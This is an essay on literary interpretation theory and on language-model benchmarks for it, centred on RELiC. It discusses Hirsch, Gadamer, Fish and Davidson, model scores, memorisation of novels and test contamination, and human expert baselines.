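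Gadamer holds that the meaning of a text always goes beyond what its author had in mind, so for him that fact about Wordsworth can't settle the matter. A modern reader for whom a stone is only a stone isn't making a mistake by feeling dread at the last line, provided that the rest of the poem supports that reading. So Gadamer would have no grounds to reject Brooks's interpretation, whereas Hirsch would reject it as probably wrong.

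A missing-quotation test could not detect this disagreement. Brooks and Bateson both need the last two lines of the poem to make their case. If someone removed the quotation from each critic's page, the same two lines would be the right answer both times, and a program could find them without favouring either theory. The test measures whether a program can identify the passage a claim is about, and critics with opposed theories often agree on that.

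Judges do argue openly about theories of interpretation, because the choice of theory can decide who wins a case. In 1885, the US Congress banned employers from bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A church in New York then hired an English clergyman. Purposivists, who read a law in light of the problem it was meant to solve, can argue that Congress wanted to keep out cheap manual labour. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1892 and found for the church. Textualists ask what a competent reader of the time would have taken the words to mean. They can point out that the Act's list of exceptions included singers and lecturers but not clergymen. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, later used the decision as an example of how not to read a law.

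### Three ways to apply a theory

The phrase "apply general theories of interpretation" could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It could describe someone like Scalia, who states a doctrine and reasons from it. It could describe someone who follows principles without being able to state them, as English speakers do when they say "big red barn" rather than "red big barn". Or it could simply mean being good at reading unfamiliar texts.

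To show that a program uses an explicit doctrine, a tester would have to see its answers change in the right way when the doctrine changes. A legal test could do this by telling a model to decide the clergyman's case first as a textualist and then as a purposivist. RELiC can't do this because it supplies no doctrine, and the program returns a passage without giving reasons.

Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on literary theory. They report that literary scholars have no widely accepted notion of a theory, and that what scholars call theories are often not explicit or logically consistent. They therefore rebuilt three as sets of checkable rules: Davidson's account of meaning, David Lewis's account of what is true in a fictional world, and Wolfgang Iser's idea that texts leave gaps for readers to fill. Then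 they wrote German sentences about newspaper articles and about short stories by Arthur Schnitzler and Wolfgang Borchert, and asked four models whether each sentence was true. For Iser's theory, the models could also answer that the text left the matter open.

Explaining the theory in the prompt helped with the Davidson sentences. With the Lewis and Iser sentences, the models generally did better when the prompt listed only the possible answers. So a model can often give the answers a theory requires without being given the theory. The models may have learned the theories in training, or the sentences may not have required them. The second explanation is quite plausible for the Davidson sentences, where the task was essentially to decide whether a news article implies a statement. Davidson's interpreter starts without knowing the language, whereas these models could already process German.

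Evidence for tacit principles is harder to get. Correct answers aren't enough, because many different rules fit any finite set of them. The tester needs cases in which one principle predicts a change in the answer and its rivals don't. For example, the tester could rewrite the shrubbery scene so that Elizabeth has just praised the three for their kindness and been thanked for it. A program that follows something like Grice's maxims should then stop matching her remark to a claim about mockery, while a program that associates "picturesque" with irony should keep matching them. RELiC's items come from published criticism and have no altered versions, so a researcher would have to write them.

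Examining a model's internal workings might help, but only if the evidence is specific enough. Kommers and colleagues suggest that self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model adjusts its representation of each word to fit the words around it, can be read as a form of the hermeneutic circle. The two are similar, but self-attention also operates when a model processes a shopping list. Schleiermacher's reader forms an idea of the whole, finds a passage that contradicts it, and changes the idea. Evidence that a model does this would have to show it making such a correction.

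RELiC is most informative about skill, since a high score on its unseen test novels would show an ability that extends to new books. The literary critic Jonathan Kramnick similarly defends close reading as a craft in *Criticism and Truth*. He argues that its practitioners produce true statements about texts, largely by working quotations into their own sentences. A program that restores a missing quotation does a small part of that work. Ruby (2024), in *Criticism as a Way of Life*, replies that criticism is closer to fiction, creative in both its method and its results. If he is right, fitting quotations to claims is still a skill, but someone could be good at it without getting anything right about the novel.

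### The poem on the beach

Some critics and philosophers think no general theory of interpretation is possible, or that readers would have no use for one. In *Against Theory* (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels define theory as the attempt to govern readings of particular texts by a general account of interpretation, and argue that scholars should give it up.

Their best-known example uses the same poem by Wordsworth. A person walking along a beach sees marks in the sand that spell out its first stanza. A wave washes up and, as it draws back, leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker may decide that the sea is alive or that Wordsworth's ghost is at work, and then the marks are a poem. Or the walker may decide that the waves made them by chance. In that case, Knapp and Michaels say, the marks only look like words. Their argument runs as follows:

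1. A theory that tells readers to look for the author's intention, or to ignore it, treats meaning and intention as two separate things.
2. But to see marks as words at all is to see them as something that someone meant.
3. So what a text means and what its author meant by it are the same thing, and every reader is already looking for it.
4. A theory therefore can't tell readers to do this, or to do anything else instead.

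Michaels (2025), in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, restates the argument and guards it against a common misreading. He treats an intention as part of what the author was doing in writing the words, in the way that greeting someone is part of waving, rather than as a thought in the author's head that a critic could compare with the page. He concludes that intentionalism isn't a method, because readers have no alternative to it.

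In *Against Confusion*, Hobbs (1988) attacks the second step. His program TACITUS looked for the simplest explanation of a sentence. He says that he has the opposite intuition about the beach, but that nobody's intuition about so strange a case is worth much, so he prefers ordinary examples. A newspaper once reported that the spacecraft Pioneer 10 carried a message "in the form of a plague", where the writer had intended "plaque". Readers laugh because the sentence means something that nobody meant. A pocket calculator subtracts 959.47 from 1129.35 and displays 169.88. Nobody intended that number, yet someone can copy it onto a tax return and be legally responsible for it. In Japanese linked poetry, each poet adds a stanza that may change the sense of the previous one, often surprising the poet who wrote it.

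The misprint is the most damaging of these. Michaels could say that people designed calculators to display answers, and that the second poet's intention accounts for the new sense of a linked stanza. It is harder to find anyone who intended the plague. Michaels could still reply that readers enjoy the misprint by imagining someone who would write such a thing. But Hobbs answers that if "intended" only means that a reader can imagine an author, it means no more than "interpretable", and the argument becomes trivial.

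Other critics accept that meaning and intention are the same but deny that theory is therefore useless. A Mind for Madness' *Replies to Against Theory* (2016), which summarises Hirsch's response, points out that even a problem with one right answer needs a theory to show that a method of solving it is sound. The philosopher Jensen Suther, replying to Michaels in *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, says that people can't help reading for intention but can do it well or badly, and that their theories affect how well they do it. His example is Paul de Man, who thought that meaning always breaks down in the end. According to Suther, this belief led de Man to treat the damaged figure of Rousseau in Shelley's *The Triumph of Life* as one more emblem of failed meaning and to miss what is particular about that figure.

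This reply seems right. A reader who agrees that Wordsworth's poem means what Wordsworth meant still has to decide whether his other poems are better evidence of that meaning than the sound of the last line. Knapp and Michaels could call that a question of fact about Wordsworth. They exempt subjects such as stylistics and the study of narrative from their attack because they consider them essentially empirical. But that leaves room for general principles about what counts as good evidence of a writer's meaning, as long as nobody claims to derive them from the nature of language. The beach example is therefore no objection to using RELiC to test a grasp of such principles.

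In *What if*, Bewes objects from the other direction. He accepts that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but denies that they determine it. His example is *Playing in the Dark*, in which Toni Morrison finds the history of Black Americans in novels by white authors, whether or not those authors intended it. Most critics would call this interpretation, and RELiC would count the passages such a critic quotes as right answers, like any others.

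### Names on a blackboard

In *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One* (1980), Stanley Fish describes leaving a reading assignment on the blackboard after a class. It was a column of linguists' and critics' surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, with a question mark after the last because he wasn't sure of the spelling. His next class was studying seventeenth-century English religious poetry. Fish drew a frame around the names, wrote a page number above it, and told the students it was a poem of the kind they had been studying.

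They interpreted it without difficulty. Jacobs suggested Jacob's ladder, Thorne suggested the crown of thorns, and Ohman might be "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". They also noticed that three of the names were Hebrew, two were Christian and one was ambiguous, and they took the question mark as a sign of the ambiguity. Fish concludes that readers produce a poem's features through a learned way of reading, rather than discovering the features and then deciding that the text is a poem. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable*, he likewise attributes agreement among critics to their belonging to the same interpretive community. If he is right, a theory of interpretation can only describe the habits of some community, and nobody can check it against an independent text, because no text exists apart from those habits.

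Hobbs answers this well too, by treating interpretation as a function of two arguments, the text and a set of beliefs. Critics who think that a text can mean anything are like people who call multiplication hopelessly vague because 2 gives 4 when multiplied by 2 and 10 when multiplied by 5. Fish's students believed something false that their teacher had told them. Their readings were sensible given that belief, and they would presumably have dropped them on learning what the list was for. The experiment shows that beliefs matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the function differs from one community to another.

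Hobbs suggests part of what the function might be. A good interpretation identifies what the words refer to, makes grammatically related words fit together in meaning, connects the parts of the text into a coherent whole, and relates the text to what the reader believes is going on, usually including what the author is trying to do. Fish's students met most of these general requirements. Brooks and Bateson both meet them too, so the requirements don't determine which of their readings is better. Any general principles readers share are probably similar, ruling out many readings without settling on one.

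Fish's argument also suggests that RELiC measures how well a program has learned what a particular community of readers treats as evidence. The test's right answers come from thousands of works of criticism, mostly by people trained to read in similar ways. On Fish's view there is nothing further to learn, but someone who disagrees with him can still accept this account of what the score reflects.

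### Malaprops

Davidson later turned against the idea that people understand one another by applying a theory they already have. *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) takes its title from Mrs. Malaprop in Sheridan's *The Rivals*, who says this when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Davidson begins with Goodman Ace, a radio comedy writer whose talk was full of similar slips. Hearers understand these slips at once, though no dictionary or rule of English would tell them to take "epitaphs" as "epithets".

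Davidson describes this with two theories. The hearer's *prior theory* is how they are prepared to interpret the speaker before the speaker says anything. The *passing theory* is how they interpret what they hear. Communication succeeds when the speaker and the hearer end up with the same passing theory. But they couldn't have learned it beforehand, since it includes "epitaphs" meaning "epithets" and may last for only one sentence. People do learn the prior theory beforehand, but they needn't share it. So neither theory is what philosophers have taken a language to be, a shared and systematic body of conventions that people learn and then apply. Davidson writes that there is no more chance of teaching people how to reach a passing theory than of teaching them how to invent new theories to fit new data.

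According to Lepore and Ludwig, the philosopher Michael Dummett objected that if Davidson were right, Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language would collapse. Bar-On and Risjord, in *Is There Such a Thing as a Language?*, find Davidson's claim puzzling for a related reason, because his earlier work had raised hopes of a theory of meaning for natural languages. A simpler reply is that when a speaker mistakenly says "epitaphs", the hearer works out that "epithets" was meant from the sound of the word, the ordinary meanings of both words and the rest of the sentence. Prior knowledge of the language doesn't determine the interpretation, but the hearer couldn't reach it without that knowledge.

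Davidson denies only that there are strict rules for arriving at a passing theory, and he allows for rough maxims. His conclusion rules out a general theory that a program could run as a procedure to get from any text to its meaning. But it still allows for a skill guided by rough principles, and Davidson describes interpretation as such a skill. Interpreting Mrs. Malaprop, for example, takes the ability to handle a sentence unlike any the hearer has met before.

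### Judgement without rules

Gadamer reached a similar conclusion from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. A judge may know the law perfectly and still have to decide what it requires in the case at hand. A second rule could tell the judge how to apply the first, but applying the second would require a third, so at some point the judge has to use judgement. Gadamer thinks all interpretation depends on judgement in this way. Schleiermacher had already conceded the point when he called interpretation an art, on the grounds that its rules don't include instructions for applying them.

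Hirsch accepts this for the first half of the process, in which the critic guesses at a meaning, because he says nobody has a method for making good guesses. Method begins when the critic tests the guess against the evidence. General principles can then exclude readings, though they can't produce them, just as the rules of evidence help judges who must still use their judgement.

RELiC falls mostly in the second half of Hirsch's account, because the critic has already made the guess and the solver has to check passages against it. General principles are most useful at this stage. Gadamer could reply that checking also takes judgement, since a program has to recognise that a compliment about scenery bears on a claim about snobbery. That is true of the shrubbery scene, and it is a reason to describe the solver as exercising a skill rather than applying a doctrine.

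### Language models in the old dispute

Language models revived discussion of the beach example. In June 2023, *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published *Against Theory*, ran an online forum on language, meaning and intention called *Again Theory*. Matthew Kirschenbaum introduced it, and Hannes Bajohr contributed *When in Doubt, Go to the Beach*. A chatbot seems to do what the wave did, producing fluent sentences that no one meant. Katz (2023) observes in *Presence in Language Learning Models* that Knapp and Michaels can say only that such sentences aren't really texts, and that anyone who finds meaning in them is under an illusion.

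Underwood (2023) draws a different lesson in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, his contribution to the forum. He thinks the success of language models supports a social theory of meaning. Twentieth-century theorists such as Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault thought of language as a shared system that shapes what individuals can say, and played down the conscious purposes of authors. Computer scientists mostly thought of intelligence as something that belongs to individual minds, but the models that finally produced good prose imitated a very large collection of writing rather than a mind. Underwood finds it ironic that scholars trained in Foucault's work now reject the models because nobody's intention lies behind their words.

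In an earlier essay, *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*, he describes how people using the image model CLIP found that adding the phrase "Unreal Engine" to a description made the pictures look like polished cartoons. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and many screenshots of games have its name in their captions. For the model, the phrase had acquired a meaning that came from how thousands of people use it, though none of them had individually decided on that meaning.

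Underwood also gives a reason to doubt that interpretation can do without authors. A model trained only to continue text made a poor assistant, so to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, its developers had to train it to treat a prompt as an instruction from someone and to distinguish its own words from the other person's. He concludes that even language models need to make inferences about speakers and intentions.

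Others doubt the parallel itself. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, compares early transformer models with literary and philosophical theories of language, and argues that the models' calculation of meaning has a fundamentally different place in the world, even where the results look alike. Goodlad, in *Humanities in the Loop*, complains that critics forget the tensions that poststructuralists such as Jacques Derrida left unresolved. Leif Weatherby joins the opposite side in *Language Machines*, taking a position close to Underwood's. *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), a review on Crooked Timber, calls Weatherby's book the most stimulating one on language models that the reviewer has read.

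The models' success shows that a large collection of writing contains much of what a system needs to produce sensible prose, but it doesn't show that meaning is social rather than intended. People wrote nearly all of those texts and meant something by them, so Michaels could say that a model has learned the traces of millions of intentions.

Most of this dispute also concerns sentences that a model writes. In RELiC, the model has to read sentences that Austen wrote and meant, and it can succeed or fail at that whether or not its own sentences would mean anything. Underwood's argument does matter in one respect. If shared habits of reading leave patterns in published criticism, a model could pick up those habits without anyone stating them, as it picked up the sense of "Unreal Engine".

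### What is left of the third step

The third step of the argument for RELiC was that a solver has to apply general theories of interpretation. That is false if applying a theory means stating a doctrine and reasoning from it. Hirsch and Gadamer could fill the same gap with the same passage, and so could a reader who has never heard of either. Pichler and Pagel's models also often did better when they weren't given the theory.

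Solvers may follow tacit principles. Grice's maxims and Hobbs's requirements are reasonable guesses at some of them, and none of the objections rules out rough principles like these. But a RELiC score can't show that a program follows them, because the test items don't vary one thing at a time.

The third step is easiest to defend as a claim about skill, namely that a solver must be able to connect claims with evidence in texts it hasn't seen before in order to find the passage. This is weaker than what Thai and colleagues wrote, but it still supports an argument for tests like theirs. A trick works because of some regularity in a particular dataset, such as critics' fondness for opening sentences, and it stops working when a tester removes that regularity. Elizabeth's reply, however, would support Monaghan's claim regardless of the dataset. If a tester keeps changing the books, the critics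 and the form of the question, each trick will fail sooner or later, and a program that keeps succeeding probably relies on how passages bear on claims, though it doesn't need a theory of how they do so.

RELiC systematically varies only the books. The task is always to identify which words an academic critic quoted, so a program that has learned what such critics tend to quote can apply that to unfamiliar novels too. To distinguish this knowledge from a general skill at interpretation, a tester would have to give the same program a different task, such as judging whether Elizabeth's reply also supports a claim that no critic has made.

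## Models given the whole novel, and the problem of memorised books

The retrievers of 2022 scored each passage separately, but by 2025 several language models could process a whole novel at once. In their follow-up paper, Thai and Iyyer gave models a complete novel and a piece of criticism with a quotation removed, and asked them to write out the missing quotation in no more than five consecutive sentences.

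### From 78,574 items to 292

Some RELiC items contain clues to the answer that a capable model can use, so Thai and Iyyer cleaned the dataset first. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, corrected scanning errors, deleted page references and rejected excerpts that weren't literary analysis or that named the chapter the quotation comes from. A text-matching rule removed items in which a neighbouring sentence of the criticism closely matched the novel, because that sentence might contain part of the answer. The filters and a human judge agreed on 87 of 100 sampled items.

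One of the two researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read all the novels, then went through 400 of the remaining items and kept 292. These items come from seven books: *The Scarlet Letter*, *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Brave New World*, *Ethan Frome*, *The Awakening* and *What Maisie Knew*. The books range from about 45,000 to about 125,000 tokens.

The cleaning should have removed most of the plot summaries and stray pages that made up about a quarter of the original sample. It also makes the new scores hard to compare with the 2022 scores, because the reviewer kept only items whose quotation a reader could identify from the book and the criticism.

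### The scores

The table gives results for models that had to explain their choice before answering. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third. The last column compares the average length of a model's answers with the length of the original quotations, for a sample of 40 items.

| Model | All 292 items (%) | 39 close-reading items (%) | Other 253 items (%) | Length of answer relative to quotation |
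|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.0 | 69.2 | 48.2 | 4.8 |
| o3 | 50.7 | 66.7 | 48.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 27.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 19.2 | 33.3 | 17.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 8.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 2.4 |

GPT-4.1 and o3 differ by one item, but Gemini's lead is too large to be luck. Gemini did almost as well, at 63.7 percent, when it had to give only the quotation. On the 40 items that an expert reader also tried, Gemini scored 62.5 percent and the reader scored 55 percent.

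A leading embedding model scored 4.5 percent, less than half of dense-RELiC's 2022 score on other books. This is probably because nobody had trained the newer model on literary criticism. The 60-point gap between it and Gemini therefore probably reflects that lack of training as well as the benefit of reading passages in context.

DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thai and Iyyer conclude from its low score that a model needs interpretive reasoning as well as the capacity to take in a long text. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got only 2.1 percent when asked for the quotation alone, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 5.1 percent. The larger model probably scored lower because it had trouble with the length of the input or the form of the task, not because it was worse at interpretation.

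*SagaScale* (2026) gives another reason to suspect length. It tested 12 models on questions about complete novels and found that most struggled with the long inputs, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was a notable exception. Some of Gemini's lead on the quotation task may come from its ability to handle long inputs. Varying how much of the book each model receives would help test this. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes such comparisons for interpretive tests in general, giving a model only a passage, the full text, or whatever a search retrieves. If DeepSeek-R1 scored as well as Gemini when both had only the relevant chapter, the gap between them on the full novel would have little to do with interpretation.

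### When the critic repeats the quotation

The filters removed criticism that reproduced whole sentences of the novel, but not criticism that reused only a phrase or two, as close readings tend to do. Thai and Iyyer labelled 39 items as close reading, and nearly every model larger than 8 billion parameters did better on these than on the rest. Gemini scored about 80 percent on them. Thai and Iyyer attribute the higher scores to the words repeated from the novel.

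Without those 39 items, Gemini's overall score would fall only from 64.7 to 62.5 percent. Close-reading items may also be easier for a better reason, since a critic discussing particular words usually makes a more specific claim about them. Replacing the repeated words with paraphrases would show how much of the rise depends on the words themselves.

### Chillingworth at the scaffold

In Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*, Hester Prynne stands on a scaffold in front of her town as punishment for adultery. Her husband, missing for two years, is in the crowd. He will call himself Roger Chillingworth. The critic in one item calls him a stock villain in dress and look: "Archimago still, stooping as he walks". Archimago is the wicked magician in Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*. After the gap, the critic writes that this was when Chillingworth stood by the scaffold and recognised Hester,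 and that he "had come there out of melodrama".

The critic had quoted the moment when a "writhing horror" twists across Chillingworth's face like a snake, before he controls it by force of will. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a different description, in which he is small, with a furrowed face, and has arranged his odd clothes to hide that one shoulder is higher than the other.

The models' choice closely fits the sentences before the gap, because it contains the clothes, the looks and something like the stoop. The expert reader considered it too, but chose the passage with the snake because the violent movement and the struggle to seem calm were better evidence of melodrama. Thai and Iyyer take this mistake as a sign that even the best models lack the expertise to handle literary devices and subtler signals.

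A reader with no feeling for melodrama could also find the right passage through a simpler clue, by keeping track of who recognises whom. Hester notices the uneven shoulders when she recognises *him*. The writhing horror comes in the next paragraph, which goes back to the moment when he recognised *her*, the event the critic mentions. The models may have missed the tone, or they may have matched the critic's topic to the right scene without checking further.

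### Why long answers help

All the models gave answers much longer than the original quotations. Thai and Iyyer call this overgeneration and note that the instructions allowed no more than five sentences. But if the critic quoted one sentence, a model could return five and stay within the limit. The expert's answers were also about twice as long as the originals.

The marking method favours longer answers. According to the paper's appendix, a text-matching program checked that each answer came from the novel, then compared it with the original quotation and accepted a similarity of at least 90 out of 100. The program matched the shorter text against the most similar stretch of the longer one, so an answer that contains the whole quotation gets full credit, however much other text surrounds it.

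Suppose a model has narrowed the search to ten sentences but cannot identify the one the critic quoted. If it answers with one sentence, it has a one in ten chance of being right. With five consecutive sentences, the chance is one in two. Allowing longer answers could therefore raise a model's score considerably when it has found the scene but has not worked out which line supports the claim.

Answer length can't fully explain the scores, since Llama 3.1 8B gave some of the longest answers, nearly six times the length of the quotations, and got only 5 percent of the 40 sampled items right. But GPT-4.1 and o3 had almost equal scores overall, and GPT-4.1's answers were nearly twice as long as o3's, so stricter marking might separate their scores. It would be fairer to tell the model how many sentences the critic quoted and accept no more than that. Marking by exact quotation can also be too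 harsh, as when Gemini and the expert chose the same reasonable passage for a *Frankenstein* item and both lost the point.

### What a model may have seen before

All seven novels are out of copyright, so they are likely to be in training data. The presence of test material, or commentary on it, in training data is called contamination. A model may have been trained on the novel, on the critic's page with the quotation still in place, or on study guides and essays that connect the same passage with the same idea. It may also have been trained on RELiC itself, which has been public, along with its answers, since 2022.

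Knowing the novel by heart is only a modest advantage when the model is also given the text, but remembering the critic's page would supply the answer directly. The advantage from having read commentary is harder to judge, because students who have read a lot of criticism also find quotations more easily, and teachers encourage such reading.

*Speak, Memory* (2023) was an early attempt to find out which books OpenAI's models had memorised. Chang, Soni and colleagues took 100 short passages, each containing a single character's name, from each of 571 works of fiction. They removed the name and asked the models to supply it. Nothing else in the passage identified the book. One of the researchers tried the task and got none right. GPT-4 got 98 percent right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 74 percent for *The Scarlet Letter* and 65 percent for *Frankenstein*. For older books, its scores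 were higher when more copies of the text were on the web. GPT-4 was also better at other tasks on the books it had memorised, such as estimating when a work was first published.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) have since measured how much of a book a model can reproduce word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, they gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90 percent, the probability of the whole continuation would be only about 0.5 percent (0.9<sup>50</sup>). For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model reached 35 percent, an average of about 98 percent per token. A model is unlikely to be that certain about a novelist's next 50 tokens unless it has memorised them.

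Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including *1984*, almost completely. Smaller models memorise much less. *CopyShield* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on five classic novels, including *Frankenstein*, and found no exact matches. By contrast, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reproduce nearly all of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

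Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 37 percent on the quotation task, although it could recite two of the seven novels used. Thai and Iyyer don't give scores for each novel, so it may have done better on those two. But being able to recite a book isn't enough to find the quotation a critic had in mind. Models might still score highly because they remember published criticism, and none of these studies measured that.

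Models can also memorise what happens in a book without memorising its words. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model without the text answered 44 percent of questions about a literary work correctly, but none of the supporting quotations it gave was fully accurate. Two other systems, which had the text, got about 90 percent. On the quotation task, a vague memory like this could be enough for a model to find the right chapter and copy out the words.

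### Withholding the book

A simple check is to give the model the criticism but not the novel. Thai and Iyyer did this with GPT-4 and labelled every item for which it could produce at least one sentence of the quotation. They also labelled quotations that were the first or last sentence of a novel, and those that critics quote far more often than any other line. According to the appendix, they didn't automatically exclude any labelled items. They report no separate scores for these items, but the labels are in the published data, so anyone could recalculate the results without them.

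That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Each model needs its own check, because GPT-4 was older than most of those in the test and Gemini 2.5 Pro may remember things that GPT-4 didn't. Even then, a model that fails without the book might still recognise a passage it couldn't recite, and one that succeeds might still work out the answer from the text when given it.

Writing new questions about old books doesn't solve the problem either. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used language models to invent short backstories for characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books judged whether each backstory was consistent with the plot. In one, Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born in London, but in the novel his birthplace is Cambridge. No model could have seen these backstories in training. Yet on a sample of 100, where guessing would get about half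 right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69 percent of the time without the book and 63 percent of the time with passages retrieved from it.

Yu and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave. In Gemini's best run without the book, only 43 percent of its answers were both correct and supported by a valid reason, whereas human readers gave valid reasons for almost all their correct answers. For RELiC, Thai and Iyyer collected explanations from the models but scored only the quotations.

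*SAGE* (2026) compares a model's assessment of a story from the text alone with its assessment from only the title and author. If the two agree closely, the model may be repeating received opinion. Even without the title, a model would still recognise *Frankenstein* from the characters' names. *MemoReason* (2026) compares factual documents with fictitious ones built from the same templates, so the structure and questions stay the same and only the remembered facts change. This is difficult with literary criticism, because the exact wording matters and a rewritten passage might no longer support the critic's claim.

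### Obscure books and new ones

Models remember famous books best. *OWL* (2025) found high recall for titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, and almost none for some less prominent works. Testing on obscure novels would therefore reduce the influence of memory. Comparing scores on *What Maisie Knew* and *The Great Gatsby*, two of the seven novels, might also be informative, though Henry James's prose is harder to read.

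Few obscure novels suit a missing-quotation test, because the test needs enough published criticism to supply dozens of items, and critics write most about famous books. Tests that don't rely on critics can use less famous texts. According to Epoch AI's benchmark pages, Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website where amateur and other writers share their work. It tests whether models can follow characters' beliefs and the order of events, and it uses shortened versions of each story to measure how length affects the answers.

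Recent books are another option, but only for a while. *One Thousand and One Pairs* used 67 recently published novels, and readers wrote matched true and false claims about them. Yu and colleagues point out that later models will have trained on those novels too, and found that models now do well on the test's public portion.

### Stories nobody had published

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University avoided the problem in *Reading Subtext* (2024) by using 25 short stories that had never appeared anywhere. They recruited nine experienced writers, who supplied the stories. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, and each writer judged the summaries of their own.

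The researchers also checked that the stories were new to the models. They used a small version of Llama 2 to measure perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* scored 1.3, so the model was almost certain of each token. The unpublished stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6.

The writers scored each summary from 1 to 4 on four qualities. This table shows how often the models got full marks on the two most relevant to comprehension.

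| Model | No misrepresented details (%) | Captured themes the writer hoped to convey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44 | 56 |
| Claude 2.1 | 30 | 43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 | 20 |

One writer said that a summary contained analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". But when writers later marked individual errors, even the summaries with full marks for analysis averaged more than one unsupported interpretation. The models often missed what a story implied. One narrator says "The cold settled into me", meaning that he or she dies on the summit, but a summary reported that the narrator decided to stay there. All three models also did worse on stories with unreliable narrators.

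Subbiah and colleagues ran the models in December 2023 and January 2024. In Columbia's March 2026 announcement of the work, *Can AI Understand Literature?*, Young (2026) still calls the models state-of-the-art, though they were more than two years old by then, and quotes Subbiah as saying that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip". In less time than that, scores on the quotation task rose from 38.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 64.7 percent for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Columbia figures are good evidence about GPT-4 in 2023 but very weak evidence about current models.

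The design has held up much better than the results, and unlike RELiC, it makes models produce their own interpretations. But it assumes that the writer is the right judge of what a story means, a view Hirsch would accept and Gadamer would not. To build a missing-quotation test in the same way, researchers would have to pay critics to write about unpublished fiction and keep both the stories and the criticism off the web.

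### Models since 2025

The latest published scores on the 292 items of the whole-novel task appear to date from mid-2025, several generations of models ago. They don't show how well 2026 models find a critic's quotation.

The closest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test, *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), which gave 17 models 236 open questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Human experts marked the responses against a reference answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9. These scores can't be compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.7 on RELiC, because they include partial credit and most of the questions aren't about literature.

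Some of the questions are likely to mislead a model that relies on remembered commentary. One quotes Othello's lines beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how they show his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. He speaks these lines before he suspects her of anything, and "wretch" is an endearment, but commentary on the play strongly associates him with jealousy. On questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording, the 17 models averaged only 25 percent, though that average includes small models and two with no training in answering questions. Foster and colleagues report that on such questions models often failed to check a familiar interpretation against the words of the passage. A missing-quotation test could likewise include claims that sound like standard criticism but have no support in the novel, and give credit to a model that declines to supply a quotation for them.

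## Human experts as the standard of comparison

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.7 percent on the whole-novel task is hard to judge without knowing how well a good reader would do on the same items. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that compared models with people and 305 that did not. Three tests of literary interpretation do include experts. On RELiC, the experts clearly beat the models available at the time, and on the whole-novel task the one expert finished slightly behind. On KRISTEVA, a test of close reading, whether the experts beat the models depends on how one combines the experts' scores.

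### Three choices from *Pride and Prejudice*

Nobody could rank thousands of passages by hand, so Thai and colleagues gave their experts an easier version of RELiC. Each expert saw four sentences of criticism on each side of the gap and picked one of three sentences from *Pride and Prejudice* to fill it. Thai and colleagues chose this novel because it was easy to find qualified people who had read it, often more than once. They used Upwork, a freelancing site, to hire six people with at least an undergraduate degree in English literature, and paid them $100 for every 100 items.

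Three experts answered each of 200 items, and on 93.5 percent of the items at least two of the three chose the right sentence. Guessing would score 33.3 percent. Dense-RELiC's best score was 67.5 percent, from a version of the program given only the one sentence before the gap. When given the same eight sentences as the experts, the program scored 65.0 percent.

The 93.5 percent is also a combined score for three experts. All three agreed on 137 items, split two to one on 62, and each chose a different sentence on one. Between 500 and 524 of their 600 answers were therefore right, so individually they averaged between 83 and 87 percent. That is still about 20 points better than dense-RELiC, compared with 28 for the combined score.

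In the same counts, two experts chosen at random agreed on 78.8 percent of items, whereas people guessing among three options would agree a third of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure, expresses agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance, which here is (0.788 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.68. This level of agreement suggests that most items had an answer that trained readers could recognise.

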